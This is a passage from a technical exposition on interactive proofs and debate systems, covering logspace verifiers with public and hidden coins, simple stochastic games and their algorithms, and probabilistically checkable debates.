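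To show that the verifier can check only languages in P, Gezer and Say give it logarithmic memory and unlimited public coins, but still only r private ones. A public-coin verifier can then simulate all 2^r possible versions of it in parallel. The new prover sees everything, so the simulator must check that the prover gives the same reply to versions that have sent the same messages. At the end, the simulator picks one version at random and adopts its verdict. Since a public-coin verifier with logarithmic memory can check only languages in P, hiding a constant number of coins does not let it check languages outside P.

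Nobody knows whether the small chance of looping is necessary. If a polynomial-time finite-state verifier must halt with probability 1, it can still check all context-free languages and some NP-complete languages, according to Gezer and Say. Whether it can check all of P is open, even if it can use any number of private coins.

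## Games against nature and simple stochastic games

A verifier with logarithmic memory can decide exactly the languages in P if it hears a prover and a refuter and tosses no coins, or if it hears only a prover and tosses public coins. Nobody knows whether it can decide more with a prover, a refuter and public coins. This can be stated as a question about a game on a graph, and it grew out of earlier work on games in which coin tosses replace the opponent.

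### Random moves in place of a refuter

Papadimitriou introduced games against nature in 1985, in which one player tries to win and the other, nature, chooses its moves by tossing coins. The question is whether the player can win with probability above ½. Condon describes these games as interactive proofs with unbounded error, because the chance of winning may be barely above ½ on a yes-instance and barely below it on a no-instance.

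With polynomially many moves, such games decide exactly the languages in PSPACE. To see how coins can replace a refuter, take the formula game from the section on verifiers without coins and let a coin set x2:

There is an x1 such that, for a random x2, there is an x3 that makes (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3) true.

The prover's earlier strategy still wins every time. If the prover had to set x3 before the coin toss, it would win with probability ½, but a refuter would always beat it.

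Suppose the original formula has k "for every" variables. If it is true, the prover wins with probability 1. If it is false, the coins make all the refuter's winning choices with probability at least 2^−k, so the prover wins with probability at most 1 − 2^−k. To move the threshold to ½, nature first tosses k + 1 extra coins, which encode a number from 0 to 2^(k+1) − 1. The game goes ahead if the number is at most 2^k, and otherwise the prover loses. For k = 1, the prover then wins with probability ¾ if the formula is true and at most 3/8 if it is false. For k = 20, the probability is about 0.5000005 for a true formula and can be less than a trillionth below ½ for a false one.

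These games can decide only problems in PSPACE, because the search through all possible conversations that puts IP in PSPACE works for them too. Shamir later proved that interactive proofs with a wide gap between the acceptance probabilities for yes and no instances also capture all of PSPACE, but his proof required the sum-check protocol.

### Known and unknown nature

*Probabilistic game automata* (Condon and Ladner, 1988) distinguishes games against known nature, in which the player sees every random move, from games against unknown nature, in which some random moves stay hidden. This is the difference between public and private coins, but with unbounded error. In the formula game, the prover faces known nature if it sees x2 before setting x3, and unknown nature if the coin for x2 stays hidden.

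Condon and Ladner proved that games against known nature with memory s(n) ≥ log n decide exactly the same languages as alternating machines with the same memory. For logarithmic memory, this class is P. One half of the proof can reuse the threshold trick. In the circuit walk with six gates, a prover with a false claim beats random moves with probability at most ¾. If the verifier starts the walk with probability 5/8 and otherwise rejects, the prover wins with probability 5/8 when its claim is true and at most 15/32 when it is false. One walk is enough, whereas the bounded-error protocol needed many. For the other half, linear programming finds the prover's exact chance of winning, so an algorithm can tell whether it is above ½, however small the margin.

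### Adding the refuter back

*The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), also by Condon, combines both players and the coins in one game. A simple stochastic game is a directed graph with a start vertex and two sinks, labelled 0 and 1. Every other vertex is a max, min or average vertex with two outgoing edges. A token moves along the edges from the start vertex. The prover chooses the edge at max vertices, the refuter chooses it at min vertices, and a fair coin decides at average vertices. The prover wins if the token reaches the 1-sink.

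A debate before a verifier with logarithmic memory and public coins is a game of this kind, with one vertex for each configuration. The value v(i) of a vertex is the prover's chance of winning from there if both players play as well as possible. The equations for a prover alone still hold: a max vertex has the higher of its two successors' values, and an average vertex has their average. Min vertices add one more equation, where j and k are the two successors of i:

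v(i) = min{v(j), v(k)}.

The 1-sink has value 1 and the 0-sink has value 0. The following game has five other vertices:

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible moves | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prover | B or C | 7/8 |
| B | Coin | 1-sink or 0-sink | 1/2 |
| C | Coin | 1-sink or D | 7/8 |
| D | Refuter | A or E | 3/4 |
| E | Coin | 1-sink or B | 3/4 |

B has value ½, so E has value ½(1 + ½) = ¾. The values a, c and d of A, C and D depend on one another. C has value at least ½, because its coin reaches the 1-sink half the time, so the prover can choose C at A. This gives a = c = ½(1 + d). If the refuter always returns to A, then d = a, so a = ½(1 + a), which gives a = 1. The refuter does better by choosing E, which has value only ¾. Then d = ¾ and a = c = 7/8. Returning to A would now give the prover 7/8, which is more than ¾, so the refuter keeps choosing E.

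### Why the players need no memory

A positional strategy always makes the same choice at the same vertex, whatever happened earlier. Suppose that every play eventually reaches a sink with probability 1, and that the prover always moves to the successor with the higher value. The value of the token's current vertex then never falls on average:

1. The prover's moves keep it the same.
2. The coins keep it the same on average.
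3. The refuter's moves can only keep it the same or raise it.

At the end, the value is 1 if the prover has won and 0 if it has lost. The prover's chance of winning is therefore at least the value of the start vertex, even against a refuter who remembers the whole play. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the refuter has a positional strategy that keeps the prover's chance of winning at or below that value.

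Some graphs allow endless plays. As with a prover alone, adding a small chance γ of moving to the 0-sink after every step ensures that play ends with probability 1. Once a similarly small adjustment has settled ties, a small enough γ does not change whether the start vertex is worth more than ½, and such a γ can be written with polynomially many digits. Adding γ also makes the solution of the equations unique. If we insert two different sets of guesses into the right-hand sides, the largest difference between the results is at most 1 − γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Inserting a solution leaves it unchanged, so two different solutions would stay equally far apart, which contradicts this bound.

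The assumption that plays end also matters for finding optimal strategies from the vertices' values. If a max vertex offers a choice between the 1-sink and a vertex that leads straight back, both successors have value 1, but a prover who always picks the second never wins. This difficulty can be severe in mean-payoff games, where two players move around a graph forever and compete over the average of the numbers on the edges they follow. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that finding optimal strategies for these games from the values of all the vertices is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the games from scratch.

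### Between P and NP ∩ coNP

Condon proved that deciding whether the start vertex has a value above ½ is in both NP and coNP, the class of languages whose no-instances have short certificates. The certificate for "yes" is a positional strategy for the prover. Once it is fixed, only the refuter still has choices, and linear programming finds the refuter's best reply. In the example, this certificate needs only to specify the prover's move from A to C. The certificate for "no" is a positional strategy for the refuter.

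The problem is therefore very unlikely to be NP-complete, because that would make NP equal to coNP. A slightly stronger result follows because the equations have a unique solution. The list of values can serve as the certificate, and every game has exactly one correct list, so the problem is in UP ∩ coUP. UP is the class of languages in which each yes-instance has exactly one valid certificate.

Condon also showed that the problem is complete for the class of languages accepted by randomised alternating machines with logarithmic memory. Such a machine has existential, universal and coin-tossing states, and it accepts if the value of its initial configuration is above ½. The problem is in this class because such a machine can decide it by storing the token's position and making each move in turn. Every problem in the class reduces to it because a deterministic machine with logarithmic memory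 can turn the question of whether a randomised alternating machine accepts its input into a simple stochastic game by listing that machine's configurations.

The margin above ½ may be exponentially small, so this class need not match what a verifier with bounded error can decide. Completeness does not show that the problem lies outside P. If the game had a polynomial-time algorithm, the whole class would equal P, and the bounded-error verifier with a prover, a refuter and public coins could also decide only problems in P.

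The difficulty comes from long plays. If the verifier had to halt within polynomially many steps for every outcome of the coin tosses, it could keep a clock in its memory. No configuration could then recur, and an ordinary algorithm could compute the values backwards from the end in polynomial time. In the general game, a play may reach some vertex only after 100 heads in a row, which takes about 2.5 · 10^30 tosses on average.

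*Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) places simple stochastic games in a class of search problems called UEOPL. An instance describes a path, and the task is to find its only end. From each position, an algorithm can quickly compute the next one and a number, the potential, that always changes in the same direction along the path. The path may be exponentially long, so following it step by step can take exponential time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class. The paper gives two proofs for simple stochastic games, one of which uses the fact that applying the value equations to any two sets of guesses brings them closer together. *Monotone Contractions* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2024) shows that UEOPL also contains the problem of approximating values in Shapley's stochastic games, where both players can move at the same time.

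Parity games, which are used in software verification, reduce to mean-payoff games. These reduce to discounted-payoff games, which in turn reduce to simple stochastic games. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou reduce parity games with random moves directly to simple stochastic games in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*. A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would therefore solve all of these games in polynomial time.

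### Why linear programming no longer works

With only a prover, linear programming replaces each maximum with two lower bounds and minimises the sum of the values, which pushes each value down to the larger of its bounds. The refuter's minimum at D becomes two upper bounds, d ≤ a and d ≤ e, so minimising the sum pushes d down, away from them.

If we minimise the sum in the example, with all values between 0 and 1, d falls to 0. Then c and a both equal ½, although their true value is 7/8. Maximising the sum gives d its true value of ¾, but the constraints allow a to rise to 1.

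Minimising a − d happens to give the right answer here. For every game that always ends, some choice of weights for the vertices would also give the right answer. But nobody knows how to find such weights in polynomial time, and a method for doing so would also solve the game in polynomial time.

Another way is to minimise the following expression under the same constraints:

(a − b)(a − c) + (a − d)(e − d).

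Neither product can be negative, and the sum is zero only if each of a and d equals one of its own successors. The minimum therefore gives the true values. But such products can create many local minima, and minimising expressions of this kind is NP-hard in general.

*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) reduces the game in polynomial time to a more general kind of optimisation problem, in which the constraints concern whole matrices. But it is also an open question whether an algorithm can decide in polynomial time if such constraints have a solution.

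### Improving one strategy at a time

Strategy improvement solves for one player at a time. It starts with any positional strategy for the prover, computes the refuter's best reply and checks whether the prover would gain by changing a choice.

In the example, suppose the prover starts by choosing B at A. Then A is worth ½, and the refuter's best move at D is to return to A. C is therefore worth ½(1 + ½) = ¾, which is more than B, so the prover switches to C. The refuter's best reply changes to E, and A is worth 7/8. No further switch helps, so both strategies are optimal.

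Each switch produces a strictly better strategy, so the algorithm never repeats one. But a prover with 100 max vertices has 2^100 positional strategies, and nobody has found a rule for choosing switches that guarantees a polynomial number of steps.

Choosing at random gives a better bound than trying every strategy. The algorithm that Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, analyses works as follows:

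1. Pick a random move that the current strategy does not use and remove it from the game.
2. Solve the smaller game recursively.
3. Put the move back. If it does not improve the strategy just found, that strategy is optimal for the whole game.
4. Otherwise, switch to the move and start again on the whole game with the improved strategy.

With two moves at each vertex, removing one forces the prover to keep its current choice there. We can rank the vertices by how well the prover could do if it kept its current choice at that vertex and chose freely at the others. If the switch in step 4 happens at the vertex ranked i-th from the bottom, the new strategy is better than anything possible with the old choice at any of those i vertices, so the algorithm will never use those old choices again. Since the vertex is random, a switch settles about half of the choices on average.

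Let T(n) be the largest expected number of switches with n max vertices. This argument gives the bound

T(n) ≤ T(n − 1) + (1/n) · [(1 + T(n − 1)) + (1 + T(n − 2)) + … + (1 + T(0))].

The first term covers the smaller game, and the average covers the work left after the switch. The result is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100, the bound is about 485 million switches, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) strategies.

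Ludwig first used this approach for simple stochastic games in 1995. Zwick extended the bound to games with more moves per vertex. With m moves in total, the expected number of switches is at most e^(2√(m − n)), or about 2 trillion for 100 vertices with three moves each. A tighter bound applies for larger m.

### Searching for the values directly

We can also start with guesses at the values. Guesses for d vertices form a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the value equations turn it into another such point. The true values are the only point that the equations leave unchanged. In the small example, applying the equations repeatedly to a starting guess of all zeros gives the exact values after eight rounds. In general, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to 1/γ, and γ may be exponentially small.

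An algorithm that chooses its points well can use far fewer applications. The algorithm in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) uses a number of applications proportional to d · log(1/ε) to find a point that one more application would move by at most ε. For 1,000 vertices and ε = 2^−1000, this is on the order of a million applications. But choosing the points takes time exponential in d.

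Their theorem also lets an algorithm handle the coordinates in blocks. An outer search works on one block, and each time it needs an answer, an inner search finds suitable values for the rest. Splitting 100 coordinates into ten blocks of ten avoids searching over all 100 at once, but the numbers of applications needed for the blocks multiply. In *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions*, Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026) used the theorem to obtain the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games. The exponent in its running time grows roughly with the square root of the number of vertices.

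*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reduces the time much further. Its algorithm keeps a cube that contains the true values. Each round cuts an eighth off every side, from one end or the other, so 156 rounds narrow each value to an interval shorter than a billionth. The algorithm must not cut off the end where the true value lies, so it needs a label for each coordinate indicating which end is safe to cut. If the value is near neither end, either label works.

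The labels come from two steps:

1. A weak test finds labels that are reliable only for values extremely close to an end. It allows boxes with sides of different lengths and divides the coordinates at the median length. Then it holds one group at the centre of the box while solving for the other, and does the same with the groups exchanged. Each of these smaller problems has at most half the coordinates. The test combines the two solutions into one point, and the value equations show in which direction that point moves.
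2. A second procedure repeats the weak test on shifted boxes and combines the labels by majority vote. It adapts AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that builds a reliable classifier from unreliable ones by giving more weight to examples they got wrong. Widening the reliable zone a little at a time would again take a number of tests proportional to 1/γ, whereas the number of votes here depends on the logarithm of 1/γ.

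For simple stochastic games, the total time is at most e^(C · (log d)³) for some constant C. This is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than e^√d. The bound counts each operation on real numbers as one step, and the paper says that accounting for the number of digits is straightforward.

If we set the unspecified constant to 1, this bound falls below e^(2√d) only for games with more than about 2.6 million vertices, so its importance is theoretical. Soleymani and Farina also report that OpenAI concurrently released preprints with quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, including those with random moves. Mean-payoff games with random moves are equivalent to simple stochastic games up to polynomial factors, so such an algorithm would also solve simple stochastic games.

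No polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games is known. In Soleymani and Farina's method, the exponent grows for two reasons. Halving the number of coordinates until one is left takes about log d levels, and the number of votes at each level has an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the number of coordinates.

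## Two debaters before a verifier with little memory and hidden coins

Condon proved that a verifier with logarithmic memory can decide only languages in NP if it judges a debate between a prover and a refuter who both see its coin tosses. If neither player sees them, the verifier can decide every language in PSPACE. Demirci and colleagues proved this for a silent verifier that reads the transcript in one direction. Because the verifier sends no messages, the players learn nothing about its coins during the debate. This verifier is much like a person who listens to a long debate, takes a few notes and tells nobody which claims they are checking.

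The refuter can also hide messages from the prover, which makes verifiers with little memory more powerful even if they toss no coins.

### Hiding the refuter's messages

In *Universal games of incomplete information*, Reif (1979) extended alternating machines to games with hidden moves. In a private alternating machine, the refuter has a tape and a part of the machine's state that the prover cannot see.

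Hiding the refuter's moves from the prover makes the prover's task harder. In the formula game with three variables, a prover who cannot see x2 no longer has a winning choice for x3. *Alternating, private alternating, and quantum alternating realtime automata* (2014) describes how, in general, several hidden choices by the refuter can follow the same choice by the prover. Hidden moves also help a small verifier, because they make it harder for the prover to lie.

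Take a machine with polynomial memory whose configurations have 1,024 symbols each. In a zero-information debate, the prover can argue that the machine accepts the input as follows:

1. The prover recites the configurations of an accepting computation in order.
2. At any symbol, the refuter may write a mark that only the verifier sees.
3. The verifier stores the marked symbol and its neighbours, counts to the same position in the next configuration and applies the machine's rule. It rejects if the symbol there is wrong and accepts if it is right.
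4. If the refuter never writes a mark, the verifier accepts when the recital reaches an accepting configuration.

This is the spot-check from the section on hidden coins, except that the refuter chooses the position. Checking one random position in 1,024 takes thousands of recitals, but one is enough here because the refuter knows where the error is.

The refuter has to write the mark before the prover makes the error. It can do so because a prover who sees none of the refuter's messages writes the same text regardless of what they say. If that text contains an error, some mark exposes it, and a debate system requires only that such a mark exist.

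If the prover could see the mark, it would get the marked position right in the next configuration and put its error somewhere else. The refuter's objection would then look false, and the verifier would accept. A prover that doesn't know where the mark is has to get every symbol right. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) uses the same technique to prove that games with hidden moves are hard to solve. One player secretly monitors a single tape cell, so the other cannot safely lie about any cell.

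The prover also cannot avoid detection by reciting forever. Demirci and colleagues give the machine a counter that makes it halt from any configuration, so an endless recital must contain an error that the refuter can mark.

Every language in PSPACE has a zero-information debate of this kind, and every language in EXPTIME has a partial-information one. In the partial-information debate, the prover recites a computation of an alternating machine. The refuter announces the machine's universal choices openly, because the prover needs them to continue, but still marks errors in secret.

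### Solving a game with hidden moves

A method by Reif and Peterson shows that these debates cannot decide more. The prover may not know the verifier's configuration, but it can work out which configurations fit what it has seen, and it needs a strategy that leads all of them to acceptance. If we treat each set of possible configurations as a single position, the game has complete information, and the marking algorithm for verifiers without coins can solve it.

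The new game can be much larger, because 20 configurations give 2^20 sets, or about a million. A verifier with logarithmic memory has polynomially many configurations and therefore exponentially many sets, so the algorithm takes exponential time.

Zero-information debates are easier to solve because the prover's text is a single string. A nondeterministic machine can guess the string one symbol at a time and use one bit per configuration to record which configurations are in the current set. This takes polynomial memory, so the language is in PSPACE.

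A verifier with constant memory has a number of configurations proportional to n, so the same two arguments give upper bounds of 2^O(n) time for partial information and O(n) nondeterministic memory for zero information. Demirci and colleagues cite proofs that both bounds are exact.

Reif (1984) states in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* that private alternating machines with memory S are as powerful as ordinary machines with time doubly exponential in S. If the refuter hides everything, these machines are as powerful as ordinary machines with memory exponential in S.

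### When hidden messages add little

If the verifier's only limit is polynomial time, partial-information debates decide exactly PSPACE, the same as complete-information debates. The players can hold the public part of the debate first, with the refuter writing a placeholder for each hidden message. The refuter reveals the hidden messages once the prover has finished and can no longer react, so secrecy is unnecessary. The verifier must then combine the two parts, which a verifier with little memory cannot do from a one-way transcript.

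In a zero-information debate, the prover's text doesn't depend on the refuter's, so the debate amounts to one long message from each player. A deterministic polynomial-time verifier can then decide exactly the languages in Σ₂P, which lies between NP and PSPACE. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, an earlier preprint by Demirci and Say, gives PSPACE as the class of languages that randomised verifiers with logarithmic memory and polynomial time can decide from debates with complete, partial or zero information. The later paper claims this only for complete and partial information.

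The refuter's hidden messages can also replace coins. With a prover alone, a verifier with logarithmic memory, polynomial time and hidden coins can check every language in PSPACE. To remove the coins, Demirci and colleagues let the refuter write the tosses secretly and the verifier's questions openly. The original interactive proof can be chosen so that an honest prover succeeds whatever the tosses, so the refuter gains nothing by choosing them. If the claim is false, some sequence of tosses leads to rejection, and the refuter can write that sequence.

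### A constant number of hidden coins

The following table shows what a verifier can decide for each kind of debate, with no time limit:

| Memory | Hidden coins | Complete information | Zero information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Regular languages | Nondeterministic memory O(n) | Time 2^O(n) |
| Constant | Constant number | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Logarithmic | None | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
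| Logarithmic | Constant number | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

A constant number of hidden coins therefore makes up for the difference between constant and logarithmic memory. A verifier with those coins is no more powerful with logarithmic memory than with constant memory.

Hidden coins let a verifier with one input head check the computation of an automaton with several. The debate adds a refuter to the protocol for NL from the section on finite-state verifiers. The prover still reports what every head is reading, and the verifier still secretly follows one head. The automaton is now alternating, with the prover making its existential choices and the refuter making its universal ones. Alternating automata with several heads can decide every language in P.

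If the refuter's moves are hidden, the prover no longer knows where the heads are, so the refuter has to report the readings instead. The verifier accepts if it catches the refuter in a lie. It then errs only on true claims, when it misses the refuter's lie. Demirci and colleagues balance the errors by having the verifier sometimes accept at random before the debate starts, whereas the verifier for NL sometimes rejects.

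Logarithmic memory doesn't make the verifier more powerful, because an alternating machine with that much memory can follow all the verifier's possible runs at once, as in the single-prover case, and accept if most of them accept. This machine needs no coins, so with complete information the language is in P. The same argument with private alternating machines gives the bounds for zero and partial information.

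### Conceding a round

In the complete-information protocol, as in the protocol for NL, the prover can make the first round last forever after an undetected lie, so repetition cannot reduce the strong error. Demirci and colleagues could guarantee only an error slightly below ½.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) reduces the strong error to any positive level by letting the refuter concede a round.

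The protocol needs an automaton that always halts. If the original automaton has k heads and |Q| states, it has |Q| · (n + 2)^k configurations on an input of n symbols plus a marker at each end. A prover who can win can do so within that many steps. Gezer adds k more heads whose positions act as the digits of a clock, and the automaton rejects if the clock runs out. For 10 states, two heads and an input of 1,000 symbols, the clock must allow about 10 million steps.

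The verifier holds up to m rounds. At the start of each round, it returns its own head to the beginning of the input and tosses fresh coins to choose one of the 2k heads to follow. Each step of the automaton then goes as follows:

1. The prover reports what all 2k heads are reading and proposes a move.
2. The refuter proposes a move or concedes the round.
3. The verifier compares the report for its chosen head with what it reads itself, and rejects the input if they differ.
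4. If the refuter has conceded, the prover wins the round and the next one begins.
5. Otherwise, the verifier makes the prover's move if the state is existential and the refuter's move if it is universal.

The prover also wins the round if the automaton accepts. If the automaton rejects, the verifier rejects the input. The verifier accepts the input only if the prover wins all m rounds.

Suppose k = 2 and the four heads are reading a, b, b and a, but the prover reports a, b, a and a. The verifier detects the false report and rejects if it is following the third head, but not if it is following any other head.

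Without a concession, the round would continue from the false report and might no longer match any real computation. The clock wouldn't help, because it consists of heads whose readings the prover also reports. The prover could keep the verifier running forever by claiming that the clock heads have not reached the end of the input, unless the verifier happened to be following a head that the prover misreported.

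The refuter can prevent this. It knows the input and has seen every move, so it notices the first false report immediately and concedes. The verifier then starts a new round with a new secret head. The prover has won one round but must take the same risk again in the next. The verifier checks the report before it acts on the concession, so conceding does not protect the prover from being caught.

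When its claim is false, the prover has to lie in every round, because if it reported truthfully, the refuter could make universal choices that lead the automaton to reject. A lie in one round gives the prover no information about the verifier's next choice, because the transcript alone determines when a surviving round ends, whichever head the verifier was following.

The verifier tosses ⌈log₂ 2k⌉ coins to choose a head. If 2k is not a power of two, some heads are more likely than others, but each has probability above 1/(4k). A prover with a false claim therefore survives a round with probability at most 1 − 1/(4k). For an error of at most ε, Gezer sets the number of rounds to

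m = ⌈log ε / log(1 − 1/(4k))⌉.

For k = 2 and ε = 0.05, a lie survives a round with probability at most 7/8. The formula gives log 0.05 / log 0.875 ≈ 22.4, so the verifier needs 23 rounds. It tosses two coins in each round, or 46 in total, however long the input is. Its error is at most (7/8)^23, or about 4.6%.

The formula is conservative here. With two coin tosses, the verifier picks each of four heads with probability exactly ¼, so a lie survives a round with probability at most ¾, and 11 rounds would reduce the error to about 4.2%.

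If the claim is true, an honest prover wins every round and the verifier accepts with probability 1. The refuter may concede without reason, but that only helps the prover.

The verifier is certain to halt only if the player with the true claim follows the right strategy. If a lying prover faces a refuter who notices the lie but doesn't concede, the debate may never end. It is an open question whether some protocol can keep the chance of an endless debate small for every pair of players.

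Gezer also explains why the method does not carry over directly to debates with hidden messages. In such debates, the refuter's secret choices can move the heads, so only the refuter can report what the heads read. A dishonest refuter would have no reason to concede after its own false report.

### Small errors when messages are hidden

With unlimited coins, a verifier with constant memory can also achieve any desired strong error in debates with hidden messages. Demirci and colleagues again have the prover recite a computation while the refuter secretly marks errors. The verifier cannot count from the marked symbol to the same position in the next configuration, so the refuter has to mark both positions.

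A dishonest refuter could mark two positions that don't correspond, to make a correct step look wrong. The verifier guards against this with a variant of Freivalds's method for comparing numbers without counting. If the marks are at positions i and j, it can toss three series of coins:

- two acceptance series, with 40i + 10 and 40j + 10 tosses
- a control series, with 20(i + j) tosses

The verifier accepts if either acceptance series comes up all heads. If only the control series comes up all heads, the verifier compares the marked symbols and their neighbours and decides accordingly. Otherwise, it continues with the recital.

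If both marks are at position 3, the acceptance series have 130 tosses each and the control series has 120. The verifier is then about 512 times as likely to examine the symbols as to accept without examining them. If the marks are at positions 3 and 4, the acceptance series have 130 and 170 tosses and the control series has 140. The verifier is then about 1,024 times as likely to accept without examining the symbols as to examine them. A refuter who marks mismatched positions therefore usually loses the debate.

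The refuter can't avoid this test by staying silent, because the verifier accepts if a complete recital passes without an objection. The expected running time is exponential in the length of the configurations.

The prover might also write a single configuration that never ends. The refuter can object to this too, but the verifier's check works only if genuine configurations have polynomial length. A verifier that could send the players messages would not have this limit. It could toss a coin after every move, announce the result and have the players start again whenever the coin came up heads. Eventually it would toss enough tails in a row for the players to finish a computation of any finite length. Demirci and colleagues use this technique, from Feige and Shamir, to show that such a verifier can decide every decidable language with constant memory. Their result requires that the prover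 see none of the refuter's messages, though the refuter can see all of the prover's.

### Logarithmically many hidden coins

For complete-information debates, a verifier with logarithmic memory, polynomial time and O(log n) hidden coins can decide exactly the languages in PSPACE. With a constant number of coins, it can decide only those in P. The simulation that proves the P limit keeps track of all the verifier's possible runs at once. It fails for O(log n) coins because they give polynomially many runs, too many for a machine with logarithmic memory to track.

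The protocol is based on the formula game. To catch a player who changes a value when repeating it, Demirci and colleagues use the same kind of fingerprints as in the single-prover protocol:

1. In the first phase, the players set the variables in the order in which they appear in "there is" and "for every". Whoever sets a variable writes its value once for each place where it occurs in the brackets. The verifier checks that all these values agree.
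2. In the second phase, the players go through the formula bracket by bracket and repeat the value at each occurrence. The verifier works out whether each bracket is true and remembers whether any has been false.
3. During both phases, the verifier uses a secret random number to update a fingerprint of each player's values.
4. If the formula came out true, the verifier compares the prover's two fingerprints. If it came out false, it compares the refuter's. A mismatch means that the player whose fingerprints it compared loses. If they match, the verifier accepts a true formula and rejects a false one.

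Consider this claim:

There is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (not x or not y).

The claim is false because the refuter can always give y the same value as x. Suppose the prover sets x to true and the refuter sets y to true, which makes the second bracket false. To hide this, the prover says in the second phase that x is true in the first bracket and false in the second. Both brackets now appear true, so the verifier compares the prover's fingerprints.

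Number the four occurrences in the order x, y, x, y. As before, 2i + 1 stands for true at occurrence i, and 2i stands for false. The prover's list is 3, 7 in the first phase and 3, 6 in the second. With the prime 101 and the secret number 20, the fingerprints are:

- first phase: (20 − 3) · (20 − 7) = 221, which leaves 19
- second phase: (20 − 3) · (20 − 6) = 238, which leaves 36

The verifier rejects. It would have missed the lie only if the secret number had been 3, which has probability 1/101.

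The verifier needs to compare fingerprints only for the player the outcome favours. Suppose the claim is true and the prover plays correctly, but the refuter changes a value in the second phase. If the formula still comes out true, the verifier accepts, as it should. If it comes out false, the refuter's fingerprints almost certainly differ, so the verifier accepts.

The earlier formula with 5,000 brackets needs a 21-bit prime, so the four fingerprints and the secret number take 105 bits in total. The verifier also needs a few pointers and counters. The version by Demirci and colleagues also chooses the prime at random, which still takes only O(log n) coins.

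A deterministic verifier with logarithmic memory can also decide every problem in PSPACE if it can re-read the transcript. If it has hidden coins instead, it needs to read the transcript only once, but it has a small chance of error. Letting the refuter hide some of its messages adds no power, because PSPACE is already the limit for polynomial time.

With more coins, the verifier can use spot-checks instead of fingerprints. The refuter recites the configurations of an alternating machine, and the verifier secretly checks one position in each. Applied to larger machines, this method lets a verifier with polynomial memory and exponential time decide every language that an ordinary machine can decide with exponential memory. Without coins, a verifier with polynomial memory can decide only the languages in EXPTIME.

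### The quantified max word problem

The max word problem is to determine how large a number one player can obtain by choosing a sequence of matrices and multiplying them between two fixed vectors. In the quantified version, two players take turns choosing the matrices, with the prover trying to make the result large and the refuter trying to make it small.

The matrices from the earlier example show the difference. A turns the vector (a, b) into (a, a + b), and B turns it into (a + b, b). The players start with (1, 0), and the result is the second entry after four choices. A prover who makes all four can reach 5. Suppose instead that the prover makes the first and third choices and the refuter makes the other two:

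1. The prover chooses A, which gives (1, 1).
2. The refuter chooses A or B, which gives (1, 2) or (2, 1).
3. The prover chooses A, which gives (1, 3) or (2, 3).
4. The refuter chooses B, which leaves the second entry at 3.

The prover can guarantee 3 and no more.

Demirci and colleagues prove that deciding whether the prover can make the verifier accept with probability above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. As in the one-player version, each message corresponds to a matrix, and the product of these matrices gives the probability that the verifier accepts.

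No polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the result within a factor of n^c, for any constant c, unless P = PSPACE. The argument is the same as for one player.

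## Debates checked by reading a constant number of symbols

The verifiers in the last section read the whole debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a verifier with O(log n) coins can decide every language in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of the transcript. They compare this verifier to a voter who is too busy to follow an election debate and hears only a few random sound bites.

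This verifier runs in polynomial time, with no further limit on its memory, and can reread the transcript. The prover and the refuter take turns writing messages of a fixed polynomial length, and both see everything. The verifier tosses its coins only after the debate ends, so it doesn't have to hide them. The input and the coins alone determine which positions it reads. It must accept with probability 1 if the prover plays well on a yes-instance, and with probability at most ½ if the refuter plays well on a no-instance.

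The coins are essential. Without them, this verifier would read the same few positions in every debate on a given input, so nothing else in the transcript would matter, and it could decide only languages in P. (A deterministic verifier that chooses each position after seeing the previous bits can decide PSPACE, but needs O(log n) bits.)

### Spreading an error over the whole text

A probabilistically checkable proof is a debate in which only the prover writes. Arora and colleagues proved in 1992 that O(log n) coins and a constant number of bits are enough to check such proofs for every language in NP. A verifier that read ten symbols of an ordinary certificate would almost certainly miss a single error among a million, so the prover has to write in an error-correcting code, in which the encodings of different messages differ almost everywhere.

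One such code lists the parity of every subset of the message's bits, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A three-bit message has eight subsets, so 101 becomes the eight-bit codeword 01011010, and 100 becomes 00001111. The messages differ in one bit, but their codewords differ in four. Any two different codewords differ in exactly half their positions.

A message of k bits has 2^k parities, which is too many if k is large. Condon and colleagues therefore extend the message to a low-degree polynomial over a small field, as in the layered circuit protocol, and then apply the parity code to each of the polynomial's values. In a field with 101 elements, each value takes 7 bits, so its codeword has 128 bits. The full encoding has polynomial length.

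The debate construction uses a general form of the theorem by Arora and colleagues. If several strings are in this code, a prover can add a proof that they together satisfy some condition in NP. The verifier needs to read a number of bits proportional to the number of strings, regardless of their length.

### Reading only a few messages

The construction has two steps. In the first, the verifier reads only a constant number of messages, but it reads them in full.

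The prover and refuter play the formula game. If each message contained one value, a verifier that read only a few messages could not tell whether the formula came out true. The prover could list all the values at the end, but it might misreport one of the refuter's, and the verifier would rarely notice by comparing a few values at random.

Instead, each message contains every line of play that the opponent has raised so far, together with the writer's answer to it. The following debate uses the earlier three-variable formula, in which the prover wins by setting x1 to true and giving x3 the opposite value to x2:

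| Round | Writer | Lines of play in the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prover | x1 true |
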